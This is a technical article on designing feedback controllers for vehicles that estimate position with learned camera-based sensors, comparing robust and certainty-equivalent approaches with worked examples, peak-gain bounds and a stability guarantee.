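# Robust and certainty-equivalent control with a learned sensor

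## The control problem with a learned sensor

Robust control and certainty-equivalent control are two approaches to designing a feedback controller whose measurements contain errors. A feedback controller is a rule that repeatedly turns measurements of a moving machine into commands for its motors, steering or brakes. A learned sensor consists of a camera, or another instrument with complex readings, and a machine-learned function that estimates position from each reading. These estimates are never exactly right. In certainty-equivalent control, the designer finds the best controller for a perfect sensor and gives it the estimates as if they were true. Robust control instead uses a controller whose guarantee holds for every sensor error up to a stated size.

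Robust control and certainty-equivalent control are both decades old, but guarantees for learned sensors are recent, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, proved the central ones. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) takes the robust approach, and *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) takes the certainty-equivalent one. Dean's doctoral dissertation, *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems* (2021), presents both. In all three works, the designer knows the machine's physics but cannot model its camera.

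### A vehicle that finds its position from images

In one of Dean and Recht's simulated examples, a drone flies at a fixed height of 40 metres with a camera pointing straight down. Each colour image is 300 by 400 pixels, or 360,000 numbers. The controller needs only two numbers from it, the drone's east and north coordinates.

The state x of the drone is the list of numbers that, together with the commands, fixes its future motion: a position and a velocity along each of the two axes. Dean and Recht use a very simple model in which the axes do not affect each other. At each time step the new position is the old position plus 0.1 times the velocity, and the new velocity is the old velocity plus the command. Any model of this linear kind has the form

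xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ

where t counts time steps, u is the input (the commands), w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and A and B are known matrices. Dean and Recht leave w out of their basic problem, so that only an uncertain starting point and a moving target upset the system; Dean and colleagues keep it in. The theory also needs two standard conditions. The system must be controllable, meaning that some sequence of inputs can bring the state to any chosen value. It must also be observable, meaning that a record of positions over time is enough to work out the velocities, which no single image contains.

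The observation z, in this case the image, depends on part of the state:

zₜ = g(Cxₜ)

The known matrix C picks out that part of the state, called the measurement subspace, which has dimension p. For the drone, C keeps the two positions, so p is 2. The designer does not know the function g, which maps a position to an image and includes the effects of the lens, the light, and the roofs and trees below.

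Dean and Recht assume that g has a continuous inverse h, which recovers the position from the image, so h(g(y)) = y for every position y. Such an inverse exists when each camera pose gives a distinct image, which they consider reasonable where the scenery has enough features. The assumption fails over open water or above a car park with identical markings, and more training data would not fix this. If two positions 10 metres apart produce the same image, any function of the image gives the same estimate for both and must be wrong by at least 5 metres at one of them.

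The assumption also fails in Dean and Recht's second example, a car with a dashboard camera, where the image depends on both the car's position and the direction it faces. They compute that direction from the car's two velocities, so the positions alone don't determine the image and the example, strictly speaking, falls outside their own setting. Dean and colleagues make a weaker assumption, which lets the image depend on the whole state and requires only that some function predict Cx from the image with an error they can bound.

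### What the camera adds to an ordinary control problem

A designer who knew h could apply it to every image and obtain yₜ = h(zₜ) = Cxₜ, an exact linear measurement of the state. The problem would then reduce to linear output feedback, which means controlling a known linear system from such measurements. Control theory has had good methods for this for decades.

Since h is unknown, the designer learns an approximation ĥ, the perception map, from images that a simpler and noisier sensor has labelled with positions. Its output is

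yₜ = ĥ(zₜ) = Cxₜ + eₜ

where e = ĥ(z) − Cx is the sensor error. Dean and colleagues call the combination of camera and perception map a virtual sensor. Learning the inverse also avoids a harder problem. Control engineers know a linear system observed through a fixed nonlinear function as a Wiener system, and they have methods for identifying the function g itself. According to Dean and Recht, the methods that come with guarantees cover only systems with one input and one output, and a controller may not need a full model of g anyway.

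Dean and Recht's approach falls between two others in robotics. In visual-inertial odometry, engineers build the camera's calibrated properties into the physical model. In imitation learning, they train a single function that maps pixels directly to commands. Dean and Recht keep the known physics and learn only the sensor model from data.

In the equation y = Cx + e, the error e is a fixed function of position, ĥ(g(Cx)) − Cx, unlike the random noise in a textbook sensor model. A drone hovering over one spot therefore gets the same error at every step, and averaging over many images does not reduce it. The controller also affects which errors occur, because it steers the drone. Any guarantee therefore depends on what the designer assumes about e, especially whether a bound on it holds everywhere or only on average.

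The task that Dean and Recht set is waypoint tracking: the vehicle should stay close to a moving target xₜʳᵉᶠ without using extreme inputs. The cost of a controller is

c = sup ‖( Q^½(xₜ − xₜʳᵉᶠ), R^½uₜ )‖∞

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries, and the supremum runs over all time steps, all permitted target paths and all starting points up to a given size. A common choice is to permit any path whose successive waypoints lie no more than a distance Δ apart. The matrices Q and R set the exchange rate between tracking and effort. If Q has diagonal entries 1/dᵢ² and R has diagonal entries 1/bᵢ², a cost below 1 guarantees that each state stays within dᵢ of its target and each input within bᵢ of zero. Suppose a designer tolerates a deviation of half a metre and an input of 2 units. A run in which the worst deviation is 0.4 metres and the worst input is 1 scores the larger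 of 0.4/0.5 and 1/2, which is 0.8.

This cost function measures only the worst time step. A controller that tracks accurately for an hour and then leaves the road for one step scores badly, which is appropriate if leaving the road even briefly is dangerous.

### The two strategies

In both strategies the controller is linear and takes the estimate ĥ(z) as its input. Dean and Recht write the certainty-equivalent controller as

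u = K_y ĥ(z) + K_r xʳᵉᶠ

where K_y and K_r are linear operations on the past and present values of the two signals. The designer chooses them for the problem in which h is known. The natural yardstick is the same controller with h in place of ĥ, and the sub-optimality of certainty-equivalent control is the extra cost that it incurs over that ideal.

A robust designer assumes that no entry of e exceeds a known bound ε in magnitude. The designer then picks K_y and K_r to make the cost small for the worst error within that bound, and adds a constraint that keeps the vehicle in the region where the bound holds. Robust and certainty-equivalent controllers receive the same signal but are designed differently. A robust design requires ε from the start, while a certainty-equivalent design needs it only afterwards, to prove how well the controller will work.

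Dean and colleagues say it is standard practice to treat a perception module's output as an ordinary signal. This practice comes from a theorem, but the theorem does not cover cameras.

### Where certainty equivalence comes from

The theorem came from work on a paint factory in the early 1950s, when Herbert Simon and colleagues at the Carnegie Institute of Technology were looking for rules by which the Pittsburgh Plate Glass company could set the factory's monthly production and workforce without knowing future sales. Klein explains in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, a history of this work, that a full treatment of the uncertainty needed the whole probability distribution of demand, which neither the factory's data nor the computers of the day could supply. The team therefore approximated the factory's costs by a quadratic function. Simon proved that, with quadratic costs,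 a planner who replaces each uncertain future quantity by its expected value makes the optimal decision for the first period.

A one-period case shows why. If a factory makes u units, sells s, and pays the square of the difference, its expected cost is

E[(u − s)²] = (u − E[s])² + Var(s)

The best u is the expected value of s. The variance of sales adds to the cost, but u does not affect it. This result does not hold for other costs. If each unit of unmet demand costs nine times as much as each unit left over, the factory should make enough to cover demand nine times out of ten, and the mean alone does not determine that amount.

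The team reported that a manager could work out the constants of the rule in three hours with a desk calculator and apply it in five minutes a month. Comparing the rule with six years of the factory's records, they estimated that it would have cut costs by 8.5% a year. Simon's paper, *Dynamic Programming Under Uncertainty with a Quadratic Criterion Function*, appeared in *Econometrica* in January 1956. A year later Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, showed that, under certain conditions, the first action of the best strategy is the one a planner would take after setting every uncertain element to its mean. The name "certainty equivalence" is Simon's, though the lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* credit Theil with a similar result as early as 1954. The same notes give small examples outside the quadratic case in which acting on the mean leads to a cost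 almost three times the optimum.

Control theorists took up the idea for systems with noisy sensors, where the present state is uncertain as well as the future. In *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, van de Water and Willems (1981) pointed out that "replace everything random by its mean" is ambiguous. The mean of a random number a generally differs from the square of the mean of √a, so the answer depends on how one writes the equations. They define a certainty-equivalent controller as one that takes the input that would be best if nothing were uncertain and, at each moment, applies its expected value given the measurements so far.

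They proved that this rule is optimal for the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem, which has linear dynamics, a linear measurement, Gaussian disturbances and measurement noise, and a cost that averages squares of the state and the input. A Kalman filter produces x̂, a running estimate of the state x that it corrects with each new measurement. The controller then applies u = Kx̂, with the same matrix K that would be best if x were known exactly.

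The designer can compute the two parts independently, a fact known as the separation principle. K depends on A, B and the cost weights, and the filter depends on A, C and the sizes of the noises. For the one-dimensional system x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, where x⁺ is the next state, equal weights on state and input give u = −0.79x̂. The gain of −0.79 is the same whether the sensor is accurate to a centimetre or a metre. A worse sensor changes only how strongly the filter responds to each new measurement.

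Neither property carries over to a learned sensor with the waypoint cost. The error e is not Gaussian, and it depends on the state. The cost is a peak rather than an average of squares, and Dean notes that for peak costs the best controller does not obey the separation principle and has no part that is clearly a state estimate. In this literature, "certainty-equivalent" therefore describes how a controller is designed and does not imply that it is optimal. How far it falls short of optimal has to be proved case by case.

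Robust and certainty-equivalent control are closer to each other in economics than they are here. In *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, Hansen and Sargent (2004) studied a quadratic problem in which the decision-maker distrusts the model that generates the outside influences. They found that a robust decision-maker can keep the first half of Simon's and Theil's method, optimizing as if the future were known, and change only the second half, by forecasting with a deliberately pessimistic model. The method can't be split this way for a learned sensor with a peak cost, and robustness changes the controller itself.

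### System responses and peak gain

To compare controllers, a designer needs to know how far a sensor error of a given size can push the vehicle. The simplest case has a single state, a direct measurement of it, and a controller that multiplies the measurement by a constant k:

x⁺ = ax + u + w, y = x + e, u = −ky

Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives

x⁺ = (a − k)x + w − ke

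An error of size 1 at one step shifts the next state by −k, the one after by −k(a − k), the one after that by −k(a − k)², and so on. If |a − k| is less than 1 these effects die out and the loop is stable. Starting from zero, the state at time t is the sum of all the past effects:

xₜ = Σⱼ (a − k)^(j−1) (wₜ₋ⱼ − k eₜ₋ⱼ), for j from 1 to t

The state is a linear function of past disturbances and errors, even though the loop feeds back on itself. The system response is the list of coefficients in that function.

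Now suppose that the error can take any value between −1 and 1 at every step. The worst sequence always has full size, with signs that make all the contributions add up. The state can then come as close as one likes to

|k| (1 + |a − k| + |a − k|² + …) = |k| / (1 − |a − k|)

This is the peak gain from e to x, also called the L1 norm, which is the largest peak output that an input of peak size one can cause. The same sum without the factor |k| gives the peak gain from w to x, 1/(1 − |a − k|). The peak gain from e to the control input is |k| + k²/(1 − |a − k|), since an error affects the control input at once and then again through the state. For a = 1.2, which makes the system unstable without control, the values are as follows.

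| Gain k | a − k | Peak gain, w to x | Peak gain, e to x | Peak gain, e to u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.68 |
| 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.64 |
| 1.8 | −0.6 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 9.90 |

The state is least sensitive to both signals at k = 1.2, but the input then reacts twice as strongly to sensor errors as it does at k = 0.5. No value of k brings the gain from e to x below 1.2, because an unstable system needs feedback, which also carries the sensor error into the state.

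If the system is stable, the designer can ignore the sensor altogether by setting k = 0. With a = 0.9, sensor error then has no effect, and disturbances have a peak gain of 10. Setting k = 0.9 cuts the gain from disturbances to 1 but raises the gain from sensor errors to 0.9. How much to trust the sensor depends on the relative sizes of w and e, so a robust designer needs a value for ε.

The same description holds for any linear system with any linear controller, including controllers with memory. In signal notation, where each letter stands for a whole sequence over time,

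x = Φ_w w + Φ_e e

u = Φ_uw w + Φ_ue e

Each Φ is a sequence of matrices Φ(1), Φ(2) and so on, where Φ(j) gives how strongly a signal from j steps ago affects the present. Φ_ue also has a term Φ_ue(0) for the immediate effect of an error on the command. The starting state counts as a disturbance just before time zero. So does a change of waypoint, once the designer adds the current waypoint to the state, which lets tracking fit the same form. The peak gain ‖Φ‖ is the largest row sum, where each row's sum adds the absolute values of its entries over all lags.

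One could search for a good controller by varying the controller and computing Φ from it. That search is awkward even in the scalar loop, where the response contains powers of a − k and so depends on k in a complicated way. System level synthesis, a method that Yuh-Shyang Wang and colleagues introduced in 2016, turns the search around. The designer chooses Φ directly and recovers the controller at the end. Not every Φ is possible, since the responses have to agree with the physics and with what the sensor measures. Those requirements are linear equations. For every j ≥ 1,

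Φ_w(j+1) = AΦ_w(j) + BΦ_uw(j)

Φ_e(j+1) = AΦ_e(j) + BΦ_ue(j)

Φ_w(j+1) = Φ_w(j)A + Φ_e(j)C

Φ_uw(j+1) = Φ_uw(j)A + Φ_ue(j)C

with the starting values Φ_w(1) = I (the identity matrix), Φ_e(1) = BΦ_ue(0) and Φ_uw(1) = Φ_ue(0)C. The equations with A and B on the left of each product express the dynamics. Those with A and C on the right express the fact that the controller can react to a disturbance only through its effect on the measurements. The scalar loop passes the test: there Φ_w(j) = (a − k)^(j−1) and Φ_e(j) = −k(a − k)^(j−1), and aΦ_w(j) + Φ_e(j) is indeed (a − k)^j.

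Every stabilizing linear controller produces responses that satisfy these equations. Conversely, any responses that satisfy them and die out over time come from the stabilizing controller K = Φ_ue − Φ_uw Φ_w⁻¹ Φ_e. Because the constraints are linear and the peak gain is a convex function of Φ, the design is a convex optimization problem, which a computer can solve without getting stuck at a poor local solution. The sequences are infinite, so in practice the designer cuts them off; Dean used 200 steps in simulations. The equations also limit what any design can achieve, because they relate Φ_w to Φ_e and the two cannot both be arbitrarily small.

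If every entry of e stays within ε, the learned sensor moves the state by at most ε‖Φ_e‖ from the path it would have followed under the same controller with perfect perception. In the scalar loop with a = k = 1.2, an error of up to 10 centimetres moves the state by at most 12 centimetres. This calculation assumes the bound on e, but e depends on where the vehicle is. An error that pushes the vehicle away from the places where the perception map works well can lead to a larger error at the next step.

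## Worst-case and random models of the sensor's error

The bound ε‖Φ_e‖ allows for the worst possible sequence of errors. Ordinary sensor noise has a much smaller effect, because errors of opposite sign partly cancel. Control engineers have standard models for worst-case errors, random noise, and disturbances of limited energy. The choice of model determines which objective the designer minimizes, and therefore which controller results.

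### Three standard models

In the random model, the errors have mean zero and are independent from one step to the next. The cost is the expected long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, as in the LQG problem. Suppose that an error of size 1 moves a one-dimensional state by φ₁ one step later, by φ₂ two steps later, and so on. If the errors have standard deviation σ, the variance of the state settles at

σ²(φ₁² + φ₂² + φ₃² + …)

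because products of errors from different steps average to zero. The square root of the sum in brackets is the H2 norm of the response. Dean derives the general version of this formula without assuming Gaussian noise. The Gaussian assumption matters for a further claim, that a Kalman filter followed by a fixed gain beats every other controller. For other distributions the best filter may be nonlinear.

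In the energy-bounded model, the designer assumes a limit only on the error's total energy (the sum of its squares over time) or its average power. The cost has the same quadratic form, but it is computed for the worst error within the limit. The matching norm, H∞ ("H-infinity"), is the largest ratio of the output's root-mean-square (RMS) size to the input's. For a system with one input and one output, the worst error is a steady oscillation at the frequency that the system amplifies most, or a constant error if that frequency is zero.

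The peak-bounded model limits the size of the error at each step. Performance is measured by a peak value, as in waypoint tracking, and the matching norm is the L1 norm. Pearson and Boyd (1987), in *Design of l1 Optimal Controllers*, describe the L1 norm as a system's peak gain and the H∞ norm as its RMS gain.

| Model | Limit on the errors | Cost | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (H2) | Mean zero, independent, known variance | Expected average of squares | Sensor noise, aggregate behaviour, natural processes |
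| Energy-bounded (H∞) | Total energy or average power | Worst-case average of squares | Modelling error, limits on energy or power |
| Peak-bounded (L1) | Size at each step | Worst-case peak | Real-time safety limits, actuators with a limited range |

The uses in the last column come from Dean and colleagues. Only the peak-bounded model lets a designer guarantee that a vehicle will stay in its lane at every step. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so over a long enough drive it will exceed any limit. A limit on average power allows a single very large error as long as the errors around it are small.

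The norms can differ even for a short response. If an error moves the state by 1 after one step, by 1 after two steps and by −1 after three, the H2 norm is √3 (about 1.73), the H∞ norm is √5 (about 2.24) and the L1 norm is 3.

### The same loop under each model

Consider the scalar loop x⁺ = (a − k)x + w − ke with a = 1.2 and k = 0.4, so that a − k = 0.8. The peak gain is the sum of the sizes of an error's successive effects (0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and so on), which is 0.4/(1 − 0.8) = 2. For independent errors, the designer adds the squares of these effects instead, which gives 0.16/(1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.44. The RMS gain is the square root of that sum, about 0.67.

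The H∞ norm is also 2, since a constant error is the worst case for both the peak and the RMS value in this loop. An error that changes sign at every step moves the state by only 0.22.

Now suppose every error is either +1 or −1. If each sign is chosen independently with equal odds, the state has an RMS value of 0.67. Fourteen errors in a row with the same sign would take the state from zero past 1.9 in magnitude, but the chance that fourteen errors all have a given sign is only about 1 in 16,000. A designer who assumes random signs can therefore plan for a much smaller deviation than one who doesn't.

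The two models also lead to different choices of the controller gain k. A k of about 0.37 minimizes the RMS effect of independent sensor errors, giving an RMS gain of 0.66 and a peak gain of 2.18. The peak gain is smallest at k = 1.2, where both gains equal 1.2. A low k spreads the controller's response over many measurements, which helps only if their errors cancel.

### Why estimation and control do not separate under a peak cost

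In the LQG problem, the expected square of the state equals the square of its estimate plus the variance of the estimation error, and the inputs do not affect that variance. The designer can therefore choose the inputs as if the estimate were exact. A peak cost, however, is a sum of absolute values over the whole response of the loop, and this sum does not split into one part due to estimation and another due to control.

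The difference remains even when the controller measures the whole state exactly. The best controller for the H2 and H∞ costs then multiplies the present state by a fixed matrix and needs no memory. Diaz-Bobillo and Dahleh (1991), in *State Feedback l1-Optimal Controllers can be Dynamic*, proved that the best linear controller for the L1 cost can need memory. In one of their examples, a system with three state variables, this controller makes the output respond only one, two and twelve steps after a disturbance. A fixed gain on three state variables cannot produce a response that ends after exactly twelve steps. The controller needs nine state variables of its own, and this number can grow without limit for other systems in the same family.

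These odd responses arise because minimizing a sum of absolute values tends to concentrate the response in a few steps, whereas minimizing a sum of squares spreads it out. Adding a penalty on the input does not remove the effect, as Diaz-Bobillo and Dahleh showed with a second example in which the best controller has order two. Later work found that a nonlinear controller without memory can do equally well when it measures the full state, so in that case a controller needs the extra memory only if it is linear. This memory is not an estimate of the state, so a designer cannot adapt an L1 controller to a worse sensor by retuning only a filter.

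### LQG control has no guaranteed margins

All three models describe signals that enter the loop from outside and do not directly cover a fault in the loop itself, such as a motor that is stronger than specified. Engineers measure tolerance of such faults by the gain margin, the factor by which the loop's strength can change before the loop becomes unstable. By the 1970s they knew that a linear quadratic regulator, which measures the full state, always has a gain margin of at least 6 decibels, or a factor of two.

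Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margin remains once a Kalman filter supplies the state. The whole abstract reads "There are none." Doyle's counterexample is a system with two state variables, one input and one sensor. Let q be the weight on the state in the cost and v the intensity of the disturbance, and define

f = 2 + √(4 + q), d = 2 + √(4 + v)

If the true strength of the motor is m times the value that the designer assumed, the loop can be stable only if

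1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

With q = v = 1, this range runs from about 0.88 to 1.06. With q = v = 60, both f and d equal 10, and a motor 1% too strong makes the loop unstable. Larger values of q and v shrink the margins on both sides towards zero. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each LQG controller, not that every LQG controller is fragile.

The result also applies to sensors, because in a loop with one motor and one sensor, a sensor that multiplies every position by m has the same effect on stability as a motor of strength m. In Doyle's example with q = v = 1, a camera system that overestimates every distance from the origin by 6% would therefore destabilize a controller that is optimal for Gaussian sensor noise. The sensor error is e = 0.06Cx, which is small near the origin and not random.

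### Errors that depend on the state

A learned sensor's error is a fixed function of position, so it can take exactly this form. When a drone hovers, the error is constant, which is the worst sequence for the loop with k = 0.4. A constant error of 1 pushes the state to −2, three times as far as the RMS gain of 0.67 suggests, so the independent-noise model is too optimistic in this case. The random model is more reasonable for a drone that flies quickly over varied scenery, where the error may change sign many times within the memory of the loop.

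The peak-bounded model does cover constant errors, but if the error grows as the vehicle moves away from its target, no fixed bound may exist in advance. Suppose that a perception map reports only half the true distance from the target, so that e = −0.5x. The same loop becomes

x⁺ = 0.8x − 0.4(−0.5x) = x

and the vehicle never returns to the target. With e = −0.6x, the deviation grows by 4% at each step and increases tenfold in about 59 steps. The error is tiny at first, and the loop itself makes it large.

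To use the peak gain for a learned sensor, a designer therefore needs an additional assumption, such as a limit on how fast the error grows with distance from the training data. A small average error is not enough, since Dean and Recht give an example in which an error at a single point causes instability.

### Random noise in training, fixed error in operation

Dean and Recht's theory of certainty-equivalent control contains both random and worst-case errors, but at different stages. The position labels used in training have the form

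yᵗʳᵃⁱⁿ = Cx + η

The label noise η is random, with independent, mean-zero entries and a known maximum size σ_η. In the drone simulation, its standard deviation is about 20 centimetres. Averaging reduces the noise at this stage. If the perception map averages 100 independent labels from images near one spot, the standard deviation falls to about 2 centimetres.

Once training ends, any remaining noise is a fixed part of the map. If noise in the labels leaves the map 2 centimetres off at some spot, it will be 2 centimetres off on every visit. Dean and Recht therefore do not assume that the error is random during operation, and their guarantee covers the worst case.

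The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, which includes the label noise and the randomly chosen places where the vehicle collects its images. With δ = 0.01, if a designer repeated the whole training procedure many times, at least 99% of the resulting maps would satisfy the error bound. Those maps would satisfy it on every flight that stays inside the trained region, but any of the others might violate it on every flight. The probability 1 − δ is therefore not the chance that a given flight goes well, and a second flight with the same map does not give another independent chance of satisfying the bound.

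### Accuracy against robustness to misjudged noise

Even where the random model is appropriate, the designer has to estimate the noise variance, usually from training data. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, study what happens when this estimate is wrong. They consider a linear system whose disturbances and sensor noise are Gaussian. A filter predicts the state and corrects the prediction by adding a fixed gain L times the difference between the actual and predicted measurements.

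They measure a filter's accuracy by its mean squared error, and its sensitivity by how quickly that error grows as the variance of the sensor noise increases. They then look for the least sensitive filter whose mean squared error, under the noise seen in training, stays below a chosen limit. They prove that this lowest sensitivity strictly decreases as the limit rises. The Kalman filter is at one end of the range, with the smallest error and the highest sensitivity. For a stable system, the other end is a filter that ignores the sensor, so it has a large error but no sensitivity to sensor noise.

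They also give a formula for every filter in between, in terms of a positive number λ. Dividing their equation by λ shows that each of these filters is an ordinary Kalman filter for a sensor whose noise variance exceeds the estimate by 1/λ. The designer therefore makes the filter less sensitive by assuming that the sensor is noisier than it appeared in training.

The one-dimensional system x⁺ = 0.9x + w shows the size of the effect. The disturbance w has variance 1, and the sensor's noise had variance 1 in training. The middle row below uses the Kalman filter for a noise variance of 6.

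| Filter gain L | Mean squared error, noise variance 1 | Mean squared error, noise variance 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.597 (Kalman filter) | 0.60 | 4.29 |
| 0.284 | 1.01 | 2.26 |
| 0 (ignores the sensor) | 5.26 | 5.26 |

The less sensitive filter loses accuracy under the expected noise but does much better if the noise is ten times as strong.

Al Makdah and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated vehicle that finds its position with a camera. They designed one controller with a Kalman filter for a noise variance of 0.1 and a second with a less sensitive filter, for which λ was 0.307. The first controller followed its path more closely when the variance was 0.1, and the second did so when the variance was 2.5. By the formula above, however, the less sensitive filter is the Kalman filter for a variance of about 3.4, so the second controller was tuned for a variance closer to 2.5 than the first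 was. The experiment illustrates how a wrong guess about the variance worsens tracking, but a designer still has to decide how pessimistic the guess should be.

Al Makdah and colleagues also tested errors from the driving simulator CARLA, in clear weather and in rain. These errors were not Gaussian, but the most accurate of six filters in clear weather again suffered the largest relative loss in rain. The theorem does not cover the simulated vehicle, because its position, once disturbed, neither returns nor runs away on its own. The researchers left this borderline case for later work. In *Learning Robust Models for Control*, Al Makdah (2023) discusses the result alongside similar trade-offs for image classifiers.

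"Robust" has a narrower meaning in this work than in robust control. The filter tolerates a wrong variance, but the sensor's errors are still assumed to be random and independent, and the sensitivity measures an average loss. This does not protect against an error that keeps the same sign while the vehicle hovers, or one that grows as the vehicle drifts away.

### Imperfect perception as a random process

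Random models can also describe perception that sometimes fails. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models a car whose perception system switches at random between detecting the vehicle ahead and missing it, with Gaussian noise in both modes. The switching follows a Markov chain, so the chance of a switch depends only on the current mode. The controller multiplies the measurement by one gain matrix while detection works and by another while it fails.

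Their aim is stability in mean square: in the long run, the expected squared deviation from the desired state should stay below some finite value. To check this, they assign a positive definite matrix Pᵢ to each mode i and measure the deviation in that mode by xᵀPᵢx. The loop is stable if, for every mode i,

AᵢᵀPᵢ + PᵢAᵢ + Σⱼ qᵢⱼPⱼ < 0

where Aᵢ describes the motion of the closed loop in mode i, qᵢⱼ is the rate of switching from mode i to mode j, and "< 0" means that the matrix is negative definite. (The entry qᵢᵢ is minus the total rate of leaving mode i.) The first two terms give the change in the measured deviation due to the car's motion, and the sum gives the expected change due to switching. A car may therefore drift while it misses the vehicle ahead, provided that detection returns soon enough for it to recover.

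Finding gains that satisfy this condition is difficult because the unknown gains multiply the unknown matrices Pᵢ. Yan and colleagues rewrite the problem in terms of the inverses of these matrices and add a restriction that makes it convex, so standard software can solve it before the car drives. A second version also lets the designer specify how quickly deviations should shrink, and minimizes an upper bound on the remaining error.

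They tested this second version on cruise control, where a car has to keep a set distance from the one ahead. In the easier scenarios, the simulated perception system missed the leading car about 11% of the time, and each miss lasted a quarter of a second on average. The controller reacted to distance and relative speed when the system detected the car, and to relative speed alone when it didn't. They compared this controller with a rule-based one, a learning-based one and the intelligent driver model, a standard car-following formula, and ran each method 500 times.

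When the leading car drove at constant speed, all four methods were stable, and the new controller had the smallest long-run error. When the leading car kept accelerating and braking, the learning-based controller was about as accurate as the new one but gave a much rougher ride, and the other two became clearly worse. In the hardest scenario, the perception system missed the leading car about 43% of the time. Only the new controller remained stable, and the others failed, with collisions about 4 and 7 seconds into the simulation.

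The method is practical when failures are short and their statistics are known. It requires the switching rates and noise levels in advance, but Yan and colleagues acknowledge that these change with weather and light. The car must also detect when its sensor is missing the vehicle ahead, because the controller has to change its gains at that moment. The guarantee applies to the average over many drives and does not limit how bad the worst moment of a single drive can be.

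The model also leaves out constant bias, which Yan and colleagues name as a subject for future work. Their cruise controller would not correct it. If the perception system overestimated every gap by 2 metres, the car would settle 2 metres too close to the one in front.

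## Designing a controller that tolerates the sensor's error

When the sensor error can grow as the vehicle leaves its training data, the designer cannot name in advance an error bound ε that holds everywhere. Dean and colleagues instead derive ε from a limit on how fast the error grows with distance from those data. The error is small while the vehicle stays near the training data, and a suitable controller keeps the vehicle there as long as the error is small. They prove how insensitive to error the controller must be for both conditions to hold at every time step.

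### Small errors near the training data

The training data consist of states x_d, each paired with an image. Let e(x) be the sensor error at state x, and measure the distance between two states by their largest difference in any coordinate. Dean and colleagues assume that

‖e(x) − e(x_d)‖ ≤ S‖x − x_d‖

whenever x lies within a radius r of the training state x_d. The number S is the slope bound. If the error at the training states themselves never exceeds R₀, then

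‖e(x)‖ ≤ R₀ + S‖x − x_d‖

Suppose R₀ is 5 centimetres and S is 0.5. If a vehicle is 20 centimetres from the nearest training state, its sensor error is at most 15 centimetres. Beyond the radius r, the assumption does not bound the error.

The slope bound compares each state only with a training state. Lipschitz continuity is a more familiar but stronger assumption, because it limits the slope between every pair of states. For example, an error could be zero within 0.2 of the training state and jump between 0 and 0.1 farther away. This error satisfies a slope bound of 0.5 but has no Lipschitz constant, because a jump is infinitely steep.

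For a chosen error level ε, the safe set contains every state x that lies within r of some training state x_d and satisfies

‖e(x_d)‖ + S‖x − x_d‖ ≤ ε

The sensor error is at most ε everywhere in this set. Each training state contributes a region around itself, which is smaller if the map is less accurate at that state. When the training states are close together along a road, the regions merge into a corridor. With ε = 0.25, S = 0.5 and an error of 0.05 at every training state, the corridor extends 0.4 to each side of the training path.

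Dean and colleagues treat the image as a fixed function of the state, but note that many of their results also hold for noisy images if the noise changes the map's output by a limited amount. The designer can add that amount to R₀.

### Small errors keep the vehicle near the data

The controller also has to keep the vehicle inside the corridor. At each time step, we compare the vehicle's state with a chosen training state, and x_d now denotes the sequence of these training states. D is the largest distance between this sequence and the path the vehicle would follow with perfect perception. It is small if the task resembles the training runs and the controller rejects disturbances well.

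The actual path is x = Φ_w w + Φ_e e. Its first term is the path with perfect perception, so

‖x − x_d‖ ≤ D + ‖Φ_e‖‖e‖

where the norm of a signal is its largest value over all time steps, and ‖Φ_e‖ is the peak gain from sensor error to state.

### The guarantee

Let δ be the largest distance ‖x − x_d‖ during the run. Combining the limit on the error with the limit on the distance gives

δ ≤ D + ‖Φ_e‖(R₀ + Sδ)

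If S‖Φ_e‖ is less than 1, solving for δ gives

δ ≤ (D + R₀‖Φ_e‖) / (1 − S‖Φ_e‖)

The slope bound applies only within the radius r, so the right-hand side must not exceed r. Rearranging that requirement gives the condition in the theorem:

‖Φ_e‖ ≤ (1 − D/r) / (S + R₀/r)

Whenever D or R₀ is positive, this condition also ensures that S‖Φ_e‖ is less than 1. Substituting the bound on δ into ‖e‖ ≤ R₀ + Sδ then gives the bound on the sensor error:

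‖e‖ ≤ (S·D + R₀) / (1 − S‖Φ_e‖)

The theorem as printed in both the paper and Dean's dissertation omits the factor S before D. This omission makes the bound larger than necessary when S is below 1 and too small to be valid when S is above 1.

The derivation can use the slope bound to prove that the vehicle stays where the slope bound applies, because the state at any step depends only on earlier errors. The starting state is within the bound on δ because no error has acted yet. At each later step, if every earlier state was within the bound on δ, then every earlier error was within the bound on ‖e‖, so the present state is also within the bound on δ.

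The denominator 1 − S‖Φ_e‖ appears because sensor errors feed back on themselves. If errors didn't affect the vehicle's path, they would be at most S·D + R₀. But an error can move the vehicle by up to ‖Φ_e‖ times its size, taking it further from the data and increasing the error by up to S‖Φ_e‖ times the original. That increase moves the vehicle further, and so on. The total is a geometric series, which has a finite sum only if S‖Φ_e‖ is below 1. Control engineers call this a small-gain argument.

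### A one-dimensional example

Take the unstable loop x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with the controller u = −1.2(x + e), which gives

x⁺ = w − 1.2e

The peak gain ‖Φ_e‖ is 1.2. Suppose the target and the only training state are both at zero and disturbances are at most 0.1, so D = 0.1. Let R₀ = 0.05 and r = 1.

With S = 0.5, the condition allows a peak gain of up to 0.9/0.55, or about 1.64, so this controller satisfies it. The sensor error stays within (0.05 + 0.05)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25, and the state stays within 0.1 + 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.4.

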